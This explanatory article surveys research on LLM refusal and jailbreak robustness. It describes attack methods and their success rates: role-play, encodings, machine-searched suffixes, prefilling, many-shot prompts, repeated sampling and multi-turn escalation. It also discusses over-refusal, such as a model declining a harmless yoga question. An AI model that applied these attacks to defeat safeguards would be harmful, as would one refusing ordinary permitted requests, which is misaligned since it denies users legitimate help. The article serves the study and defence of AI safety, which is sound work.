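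In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-6 Astra wrongly refused more prompts than its predecessor, but it also handled more of the most severe prompts safely. If safe handling counts as refusal, the distance between the means grew from about 3.9 for the older model to 4.9 for Astra. If OpenAI had only made the older model more cautious, that model would have had to refuse about 16% of the harmless prompts to match Astra's safe handling, whereas Astra refused 2.2%. This calculation is rough and assumes the bell curves are accurate, but it suggests that a model can refuse more harmless requests than its predecessor and still be considerably better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

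### One direction inside the model

Work on the insides of models offers a possible reason why the two errors so often move together. At each point in a text, a model's activations form a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

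$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result, $\mathbf{r}$, is a direction in that space. The researchers calculated a candidate for each layer of the model and each position between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, then kept the one that controlled refusal most while disturbing the model's other behaviour least.

They did this for 13 open models from five families, the largest with 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from a model's activations, the model largely stopped refusing a separate set of 100 harmful requests, nearly all of which it had refused before. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list three health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

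If one internal signal controls most refusals, then training that strengthens the signal, or lets a weaker one trigger a refusal, will affect both the question about yoga and the question about bombs. A request's position along $\mathbf{r}$ would work roughly like the danger score in the example. This is an inference, since Arditi and colleagues altered finished models and didn't study what happens to the direction during training.

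On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the smallest Llama 2 model complied with none of the plain requests and 0.1% of the hand-written jailbreaks, while Alibaba's Qwen 7B complied with 7% and 28.4%. Llama 2, which had the reputation for refusing, was harder to jailbreak by hand. But once the researchers had removed the refusal direction and left out the models' system prompts, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests and Qwen to 74.8%. Llama 2's system prompt lowered its figure to 22.6%, though anyone who has the weights can leave the prompt out. An attacker needs the weights to remove the refusal direction, so the result doesn't apply to someone typing into a chat window, although other attackers broke Llama 2 with prompts alone.

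Later researchers found that a single direction doesn't fully explain refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of their findings. Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, so the one Arditi and colleagues found isn't unique. Also in 2025, Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model still represented the request as harmful but no longer refused it.

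The second correction matters more here. If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, some jailbreaks stop the model from refusing even though it still recognises the harm. Making the model readier to see harm everywhere would do little to prevent these jailbreaks, but a developer could use the recognition that remains to trigger another safeguard.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted refusals into 11 types, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is too vague. Each type had its own direction, a more complicated geometry than the 2024 paper suggested. Pushing the model along any of these directions still produced much the same trade-off, in which refusing more also meant refusing more harmless requests. The proposed explanation is that all the types share a core of internal features, while other features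 mostly affect the style of the refusal.

The link between refusing more often and being harder to jailbreak doesn't always hold. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that doesn't push the model towards refusal. It compares how widely the model spreads its attention while writing with how widely it did so while reading the prompt, and damps part of the model's processing when the difference persists. In tests on three open models against seven kinds of jailbreak, it stopped at least 97% of attacks on average on two of the models. On all three, it beat seven rival defences on robustness and over-refusal together.

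Dang and colleagues also plotted how Llama 3.1 represents jailbreaks and harmless prompts internally. Some kinds of jailbreak partly overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest, much as the disguised requests do in the example. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to three, so requests that overlap in a plot may still be separable inside the model. The high scores were also measured on existing attacks, and an attack designed to get past TERM could succeed more often.

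### Four models that refused everything

Even a perfect record of refusal can leave large differences unmeasured. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A refusal is one path through a tree of possible answers. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (October 2026), Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues measured how much probability lay on the harmful paths.

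They define the harmful reachability of a prompt $x$ as the total probability of all harmful continuations up to a given length $L$:

$$H_L(x) = \sum_{y \,\text{harmful}} p(y \mid x).$$

The number of possible continuations multiplies with each token, so nobody can add them all up. Kapoor and colleagues kept at most the two most likely tokens at each step and stopped after eight steps, which leaves no more than 256 branches. A second model judged the outcome of each branch, and the researchers added the probabilities of the harmful ones.

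They applied this to four small open models and 100 harmful requests. When the models always chose the likeliest next token, all four refused all 100, so a standard test would have given each an attack success rate of 0%. But the hidden probabilities ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.004 for two Qwen 2.5 models to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. On average, about a fifth of Mistral's probability went to harmful responses, on requests it had seemed to refuse every time.

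The ranking changed when the models were attacked with 18 known jailbreak templates. The result for each request came from the template that made a harmful response most likely.

| Model | Attack success rate, plain requests | Hidden harmful probability, plain requests | Requests broken by at least one template | Hidden harmful probability, worst template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |
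| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral 7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |

The two Qwen models looked about as safe as Llama on plain requests but did worse than Mistral under attack. So even a better measurement of how firmly a model refuses plain requests didn't predict how well it would resist jailbreaks. The 76.7% attack success rate against Llama is compatible with Llama's much lower hidden probability, because a request counted as broken if just one of many sampled answers was harmful.

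Kapoor and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts harmful answers. For 30 of the requests and all 18 templates, they drew 100 answers from each model and had a different judge count the harmful ones. Combinations with more hidden probability tended to produce more harmful answers, with rank correlations from 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model. Choosing the template with the highest hidden probability raised the success rate by 2.6 to 7.4 times compared with choosing one at random.

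The largest of these models has 8 billion parameters, and none had the filters that surround commercial products. The judge had to decide where an answer was heading from only eight tokens, or a few words. Outsiders can't run the full analysis on most commercial models, because it needs the probabilities behind each word. The experiment also didn't measure over-refusal. Still, it shows that four models with identical refusal records can differ by a factor of about a hundred in how close they are to a harmful answer.

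### Putting both errors in one score

Some testers now measure the two errors together. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. The index draws on five evaluations, according to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026). Four are versions of the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques.

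The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Artificial Analysis justifies this weighting by saying that the harms the score covers are ones almost everyone condemns and have no legitimate use. The score leaves out areas such as bias and ideological preference, where people disagree about what the model should do.

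The weight given to each rate can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 92%. With equal weights, B leads by 91 to 84. With a hypothetical weight of three quarters on refusing harmful requests, A would lead by 91 to 90.5. Neither ranking is wrong, because a hospital's public chatbot and a security company's internal tool should weigh the two errors differently. A single published score uses only one set of weights, so a buyer would do better to look at the two rates separately.

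The index also tests open and closed models differently. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models itself without safety classifiers, since a motivated attacker would face them that way. Filters can therefore account for part of a closed model's score, while an open model has only its training. A high score shows resistance to common techniques, and the company plans to add more sophisticated ones in later versions.

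### Answering part of the question

Instead of refusing or fully complying, a model can respond usefully while leaving out the harmful part of an answer. Cui and colleagues therefore call refusal "a false binary". OpenAI tried to train for this with "safe completions", introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its older refusal training taught the model to judge the request, then either answer in full or decline. Safe-completion training instead scores the model's answer, rewarding helpfulness and penalising unsafe content, with larger penalties for more dangerous content.

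Someone who asks how ransomware spreads through a hospital network might be an IT manager or a criminal. A model trained this way can explain which weaknesses let it spread and how to fix them, without providing working code. In terms of the threshold example, the model doesn't need to tell the two people apart as precisely, because it gives both an answer that would do limited damage if a criminal used it. Both kinds of error do less harm, even if they happen just as often. Anthropic's practice of passing some of Claude Fable 5's requests to an older model has a similar effect, since the user at least gets an answer.

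An attacker can exploit partial answers by asking for a project in small pieces that each look acceptable, then combining the answers. The model also has to judge correctly which details are dangerous, and in biology that may take an expert.

Safe completions also make models harder to score. Cui and colleagues detected refusals of their 80,000 prompts by searching the responses for typical phrases. Arditi and colleagues did something similar, but added a second check because the search doesn't show whether an answer is harmful. A model that helps with the safe half of a harmful request may never use those phrases. A test that only counts refusals would record that as compliance, and a developer who moved from refusals to safe completions would seem to have made the model less safe.

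### When over-refusal is worth its cost

Sometimes a developer should accept a lot of wrongful refusals. Let $p$ be the chance that a request is harmful, $h$ the damage if the model helps with a harmful one, and $b$ the cost of refusing a harmless one. If a refusal really prevents the damage, refusing is better whenever

$$p > \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

If complying with a harmful request would do 10,000 times as much damage as wrongly refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above one in 10,000. For biological weapons, the ratio could be much larger.

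Such a rule refuses many innocent people. Suppose a model receives a million biology questions, ten of them from someone planning an attack, and its safeguards wrongly refuse 2% of the harmless ones. It would turn away about 20,000 people to stop at most ten dangerous questions. If each of those people loses ten minutes, the total is around 3,300 hours of work. That loss is worth accepting to prevent a pandemic but not to prevent ten mediocre phishing emails, which is a good reason to keep the strictest settings to a few narrow subjects.

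This argument's weak point is its assumption that a refusal prevents the damage. Someone with a real plan will rephrase the question and try again. If such people eventually get through 97% of the time, as in the example with five disguises, a refusal prevents only 3% of the expected damage, and the threshold for refusing rises from one in 10,000 to about one in 300. Strictness can still be worthwhile when the damage is large enough, but it prevents far less damage than you would expect from the refusal rate. A developer might get more protection, without annoying users more, by making disguises less effective or by closing accounts that keep trying them.

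Most people who give up after one refusal had a harmless reason for asking. OpenAI says a model should answer a small shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, for example. Someone worried about a friend might ask OR-Bench's question about the physical effects of self-inflicted injuries, and a refusal could itself do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also publishes how often its classifiers wrongly block requests, which lets outsiders see some of the effect on legitimate users.

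Vetted access helps a vaccine researcher at a large institute, whose employer can apply for it. It is less useful to a student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no office. Those users can turn to a more permissive model, but so can an attacker. In 2025, someone whom Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused could have taken the same question to DeepSeek-R1. In the FORTRESS test, DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever refused a harmless request, and its risk score was more than five times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

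## Which heavily safety-tuned models were later broken by new kinds of attack?

When Anthropic's early Claude models and Meta's Llama 2 Chat were released, they resisted most of the jailbreaks in circulation. Researchers later broke all of these models with kinds of attack that their refusal training hadn't covered. Since late 2024, OpenAI has trained models to reason about safety rules before they answer, but researchers have found ways past some models trained this way too.

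### Claude v1.3 and role-play

Many popular jailbreaks of early 2023 asked the model to play a character with no rules. Anthropic released Claude v1.3 that April and called it "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks". In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested it on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Role-play never worked on Claude. One prompt from the Jailbreak Chat website got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 75% of the requests, but got none from Claude. Claude also refused a harmless question inside a role-play, so it had probably learned to refuse the role-play format as much as harmful content.

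That protection depended on attackers using a familiar format. When Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in a standard text encoding that Claude could read, it gave harmful answers to 38% of them. Combining several simple tricks raised the figure to 84%, and at least one attack worked on each of the 32 requests. The researchers also tested 317 requests they hadn't looked at while designing the attacks, and at least one of three attacks worked on 99% of them.

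Wei and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which they call competing objectives. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can make these aims conflict by adding a harmless-looking instruction that makes a refusal unlikely. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of a refusal, it gave harmful answers to 25% of the requests. When they reversed the instructions, it gave no harmful answers.

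Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to refuse from a much narrower range of text than it learns to read from, so it can understand some requests that it has never learned to decline. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't make sense of the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to only 3% of them, while the more capable GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34%. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models bigger wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse.

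Role-play and encoding tricks now work much less often when used alone. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, give rough success rates of 10–20% for role-play and 5–15% for encodings, but they don't say which models the ranges describe.

### Claude 2, Llama 2 and machine-written suffixes

Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat both came out in July 2023. Until then, people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, and developers had trained their models to resist those. That same month, Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program searched for a suffix, a string of often meaningless text that makes a model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

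The search needs access to a model's internals, so the researchers ran it on open models and then tried the suffixes on commercial ones. They started with Vicuna, a family of models trained on ChatGPT's answers, and later added a second family, Guanaco. The table shows how many of 388 harmful requests succeeded.

| Model | No attack | Suffix built on Vicuna | Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four suffixes |
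|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The comparison that made Claude 2 look far stronger than its rivals was uneven. The attacks were developed on Vicuna, which is in effect a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks built on a copy tend to work well on the original. Zou and colleagues pointed this out and suggested that using a similar copy of Claude would make the test fairer. The Claude 1 results support their point. Suffixes from Vicuna alone succeeded against Claude 1 only 2.6% of the time, but adding Guanaco to the search raised the rate to 37.6%.

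Other differences also affected the results. PaLM-2 had eight chances to give a harmful answer to each prompt, while the GPT and Claude models had one. Zou and colleagues suspected that a filter on Claude's chat interface blocked some requests before they reached the model. They got harmful content from Claude 2 by manually adding a short word game before the attack, but they reported this as an example, without a success rate.

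Researchers could attack Llama 2 directly because Meta publishes its weights. The best earlier search method found a reusable suffix that worked on 35% of new requests, and a newer method found one that worked on 84%. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the same search on Claude 2, so these results don't show that Llama 2 was weaker. Part of Claude's apparent strength came from keeping its weights private, which is a real advantage against ordinary attackers but isn't evidence of better refusal training.

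Zou and colleagues told the developers about the attack before publishing and expected their own examples to stop working. Shida and colleagues report that newer models defend better against such suffixes. But suffix search remained useful to attackers willing to adapt it.

### A different attack for each model

In spring 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion wrote in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that the Llama 2 and Claude models still had "high robustness against existing attacks". The highest attack success rates they could find in earlier work were 30% and 38% for the two larger Llama 2 models and 61% for Claude 2.0. Attacks on the smallest Llama 2 model had already reached 92%.

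Those figures mostly came from applying the same methods to many models, so a low score was reassuring only if an attacker who studied that specific model would do no better. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by writing a prompt template and adjusting it for some of the models. Where a developer's interface showed how likely each next word was, they also used those probabilities to improve a suffix added to the prompt by trial and error.

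The attacks succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against all three sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and on 96% of them against GPT-4 Turbo. The standard template alone had a 0% success rate against Llama 2 and GPT-4o, so testers who stopped there would have reported that both models resisted every attempt. A rewritten template raised the success rate against GPT-4o to 72%, and the suffix search raised it to 100%.

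The researchers couldn't see Claude's probabilities, so they instead reused a suffix they had developed on GPT-4 and, separately, used prefilling, a feature that lets a developer write the opening words of the model's answer.

| Model | Suffix from GPT-4 | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100%, with some false positives |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
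| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

Claude 2.1, notorious for refusing harmless requests, was also the hardest of these models to jailbreak. Its strictness seems to have helped, but prefilling still reached a measured success rate of 100% with up to 100 tries per request. The true rate is probably lower, because the judge sometimes counted harmless answers as successes. Claude 2.1's successors were less resistant in some ways. The borrowed suffix worked every time on Claude 3 Sonnet, though it had never worked on Claude 2.1.

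The test used only fifty requests, and Andriushchenko and colleagues warn that even a top score from the judge doesn't mean an answer would be useful to an attacker. But when they checked the answers by hand and with other judges, the success rates stayed close to 100% in almost all cases.

Developers can block some of these attacks. OpenAI had already made earlier attacks useless by changing an interface setting that attackers used to extract probabilities. The developer of a closed model can also disable prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, but anyone who runs a model with published weights can still do this, and the same will be true of future open models. No single method worked on all the models, so a future model could resist all of these attacks and still have a weakness of its own.

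### Why the first few words matter

The suffix searches and prefilling both target the start of the answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why that works so well. On 330 harmful instructions, the smallest Llama 2 Chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Google's Gemma 7B began its answers just as uniformly.

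The researchers then tested the base version of each model, from before any refusal training, with the start of a refusal already written into its answer. The base Llama 2 normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model trained only to predict text will usually continue a refusal that has already begun, so refusal training can score well just by making those opening words likely.

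To find out whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models one token at a time. They supplied a request $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, then measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{trained}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

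This quantity is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions diverge. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would have. As the researchers supplied longer openings of harmful answers, the attack success rate against the trained models rose from near zero to over 50%.

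Training naturally produces this pattern. People who write example answers for a model rarely write one that starts giving harmful instructions and then stops. Later in training, developers reward or penalise answers the model writes itself. If those answers already begin with a refusal, the model gets almost no practice at recovering from a harmful start.

Qi and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made it more resistant to attacks that use suffixes, prefilling or repeated sampling. So language models don't inevitably have this weakness, although the researchers tested models that are now old against attacks they already had in mind.

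In some newer models, refusal still depends heavily on the opening words of the response. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, with a copy instructed to be safe. On 500 harmful requests, the two differed most within the first 10 tokens of the response, and the difference faded after about 30.

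### Longer prompts, more tries and longer conversations

In 2023 the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once, grew from the length of an essay to that of several novels. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) showed that this change, which developers saw as a convenience for users, also made a new attack possible. The attacker fills a long prompt with made-up exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end.

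*Many-shot Jailbreaking*, by Anil, Durmus and colleagues, showed that a model that still refuses harmful requests after seeing a few examples of an assistant complying may not refuse after seeing hundreds. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make all five models compared, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, adopt harmful behaviour on a test of malicious personality traits. That test used yes-or-no questions, and getting a harmful answer to those is much easier than getting useful instructions. But on requests about weapons, disinformation and similar topics, Claude 2.0's rate of harmful answers was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

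The examples didn't have to cover the same subject as the final question, as long as they were varied. This matters because someone who wants help with a biological weapon presumably doesn't have hundreds of expert answers on the subject to paste in.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect follows a power law. With $n$ examples in the prompt,

$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful answer})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K.$$

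Here $C$ reflects how unlikely a harmful answer is with few examples, $\alpha$ is how quickly further examples reduce that resistance, and $K$ is the floor on resistance. Ordinary safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start, but it didn't reduce $\alpha$. If $K$ is zero, $\alpha$ is one half, and training doubles $C$, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, and a longer context window can hold them.

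The attack uses the same ability that lets models learn useful tasks from examples in a prompt, and the larger models in the study learned faster. Suppressing this ability would make a model worse at ordinary work. Anthropic trained a model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack, but the attack still succeeded with more examples. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked much better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic put such measures in place and briefed other developers before publishing. The extra step protects products that include it, but not open models run without it.

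*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that takes even less skill, in which a program repeatedly sends the same request with trivial changes until one version gets through. The attacker only needs to see the model's replies. Xu and colleagues group this attack with others that alter the surface of a prompt but leave it readable to a person.

This kind of attack exploits the fact that a model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again. A model chooses its words partly at random, so if a refusal depends on the first few words, a different opening can lead the model to comply. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that an older attack, which rephrases requests persuasively, succeeded against the smallest Llama 2 46% of the time with one run per request and 92% with ten. Successor models whose answers vary still have this weakness to some extent.

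An attacker can also spread a request over a conversation. Crescendo, an attack from 2024, starts with harmless topics and moves gradually towards the harmful one. Safeguards that judge each message separately can miss it because no single message looks bad. Shida and colleagues' overview gives it a success rate above 70%. Developers now include long conversations in their own tests, but the weakness remains. None of the models in Cisco's 2026 tests resisted every attack.

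### Models that reason before they answer

If models often decide too early whether to refuse, an obvious remedy is to make them think first. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. OpenAI used the method on its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1.

OpenAI called the o1 models its "most robust models to date" on its hardest jailbreak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder says new AI safety approach may apply to AGI* reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the company's own comparison. In outside tests, o1 did as well as any model on Holistic AI's jailbreak prompts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave safer answers than o1 in the FORTRESS test.

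The method relies on a model recognizing disguised requests when it has time to think. Shida and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained the same way, by combining several familiar disguises in a single prompt. The attacks succeeded 14.3% of the time with one disguise and 71.4% with the best combinations.

Those percentages sound more precise than they are, because the researchers tested only seven categories of harm and the figures correspond to success in one and five of them. They believe the extra tasks in the prompt overload the model's safety reasoning, but this is a guess, because they didn't measure that reasoning. The result fits the older idea of mismatched generalisation, since a model can learn to resist several tricks separately without learning to resist them together.

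In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined what the thinking does in gpt-oss-20b and three other open reasoning models. A simple statistical test could predict whether a model would eventually refuse from its internal activations at the first token of its thinking. The test scored between 0.84 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The first token itself was a poor predictor, so the information was in the activations rather than the visible text.

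They also cut the thinking short at various points and had the model write eight final answers from each point. If a share $q$ of those answers were refusals, they scored the disagreement as

$$4q(1-q),$$

which is 0 when all eight answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only a fifth of the thinking, the average was already below 0.2. For comparison, a split of 95% to 5% would score 0.19. The models often wrote as though they were weighing both sides, but about 74% of these apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already almost fixed.

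Ri and colleagues acknowledge that an early decision isn't always a bad one, because many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. But when they compared the models' answers with thinking on and off, the usual outcome stayed the same for 70–97% of prompts. Thinking made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. It made gpt-oss-20b refuse more of both, while the other three complied with more of both. In terms of the earlier threshold example, thinking mostly changed how cautious the models were, not how well they told the two kinds of request apart.

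In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested how thoroughly this kind of training replaces a model's original behaviour. They trained six small models to copy the safety reasoning of larger ones. The small models learned to reason about the rules but still gave some unsafe answers, which internally resembled the original model's behaviour more than the safe answers did. For many of the requests that a model answered unsafely, it gave a safe answer in at least five of eight tries.

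Pathmanathan and Huang used this inconsistency as a defence by having the model write eight answers and keeping the one that least resembled the original model's behaviour. This cut attack success by an average of 28–35% across three tests. An attacker can exploit the same inconsistency by retrying and waiting for the worst answer. OpenAI's largest models may not have the same problem, since the study used models of at most 14 billion parameters and trained them on reasoning taken from other models.

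The clearest recent evidence that refusal training fails to generalise comes from Huawei. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave open reasoning models extra safety training on 2,500 openly harmful requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, deliberately leaving out jailbreaks. One of the models, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, failed on 83% of a set of disguised harmful requests both before and after this training. Its failure rate fell from 59% to 38% on another set of attacks, but only from 56% to 52% on a test made of multi-turn conversations.

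Wang and colleagues then trained the original models on 72,000 trick questions, almost none of them about safety. A typical question is whether staying up late makes your life longer because it gives you more waking hours. The training reduced failures on the disguised requests from 83% to 72% for the DeepSeek model and from 82% to 64% for Qwen3-4B, and neither model refused more harmless questions. A 64% failure rate is still very high, but the experiment suggests that developers can make disguises less effective without making a model stricter. The researchers also used a special training method, so the trick questions may not account for all of the improvement.

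Large reasoning models vary just as much in whether a new version fixes an old weakness. A jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor still worked on V4-Pro, while GPT-6 Astra, even without its filters, refused nearly all of the biology jailbreaks that GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly complied with. But OpenAI already knew about those attacks, and Llama 2 also resisted many of the attacks known at the time until researchers designed new ones for it.

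## Why do defences that report near-zero attack success fail later?

The people who invent a defence are usually the first to test it. They collect jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, run them against the defended model, and report how many still succeed. This test is fixed because the attacks existed before the defence and don't change in response to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies the defence, or learns from its responses, and keeps changing the attack until it works.

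The choice of test can change which defence looks better. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares three defences on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful requests. The self-reminder restates the model's safety obligations in the prompt, spotlighting marks part of the prompt as data that the model shouldn't obey, and the layered defence checks both the model's input and its output.

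| Defence | Attack success, fixed test | Attack success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The self-reminder and spotlighting are too close to tell apart on the fixed test, but spotlighting fails about twice as often against the adaptive attack. The layered defence does best in both columns, but on another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, its failure rate rose from about 10% to 45%.

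Fixed tests are biased in one direction. Let $s(a, D)$ be the success rate of attack $a$ against defence $D$, let $A$ be all the attacks that someone could use, and let $F$ be the list in the test. Then

$$\max_{a \in F} s(a, D) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} s(a, D).$$

If the judge makes no mistakes, a fixed test can only understate the best attack's success rate. The gap is likely to be large, because the inventors knew about the attacks in $F$ while designing $D$ and could keep adjusting $D$ until those attacks failed. They also have little reason to search hard for other attacks, since failed attacks make their paper's results look better.

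### The precedent from image recognition

Researchers who defended image classifiers had the same problem years earlier. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier get it wrong. Attackers usually find one using the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were reported to work against attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven of them made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that blocked gradient calculation. This stopped the standard attacks but left the classifier just as easy to fool. Once the researchers found ways to estimate a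 usable gradient, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the defences, used alone, had 0% accuracy on images altered by the attacks.

One of the two defences that didn't hide the gradient was adversarial training, in which the classifier trains throughout on new attacks computed against it. It still classified 47% of the altered images correctly, and the attacks didn't contradict its inventors' claims.

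Athalye and colleagues also suggested a way to catch bad tests. If an attacker may change an image without limit, the attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace the image entirely. A success rate below 100% means something is wrong with the attack.

Almost no researchers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. That year, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and got past every one. The defences' inventors had often reused an attack that had broken another defence, without adapting it to their own. Others had set their attack to maximise a quantity that didn't track success well, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers, but no single one would have broken all thirteen.

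Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't prove that every defence of the period was broken. But they didn't leave out any that withstood their attacks, and the inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked. So a statement that a defence "was tested against adaptive attacks" is weak evidence without details of how hard the testers tried.

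A few approaches have held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists adversarial training and certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee. Adversarial training is hard to do with large models, reduces accuracy on normal images and doesn't protect against other kinds of attack. The guarantees of certified defences usually cover only the smallest of the image changes that a person wouldn't notice.

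### Circuit breakers

Andy Zou, who led the 2023 work on machine-written suffixes, later helped develop one of the best-known defences against jailbreaks. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) observed that refusal training leaves a model able to write harmful answers once an attacker gets past the refusal. So they tried to disrupt the harmful answer itself, regardless of which attack produced it.

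Their method compares the activations of the original model, $h_{\text{orig}}$, with those of a copy in training, $h_{\text{cb}}$. On examples of harmful answers, the training minimises

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{orig}}, h_{\text{cb}})\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Minimising it pushes the copy's activations away from those that the original model used to write the harmful text. On harmless examples, the training instead minimises the distance between the two:

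$$L_{\text{keep}} = \lVert h_{\text{orig}} - h_{\text{cb}} \rVert_2.$$

During training, the weight on the first term halves, while the weight on the second rises from zero to the same value. For models that already refuse well, the researchers removed the harmful requests from the examples and kept only the answers, so that the copy would learn what to do after its refusal failed. A model trained this way often produces gibberish when it starts to give a harmful answer.

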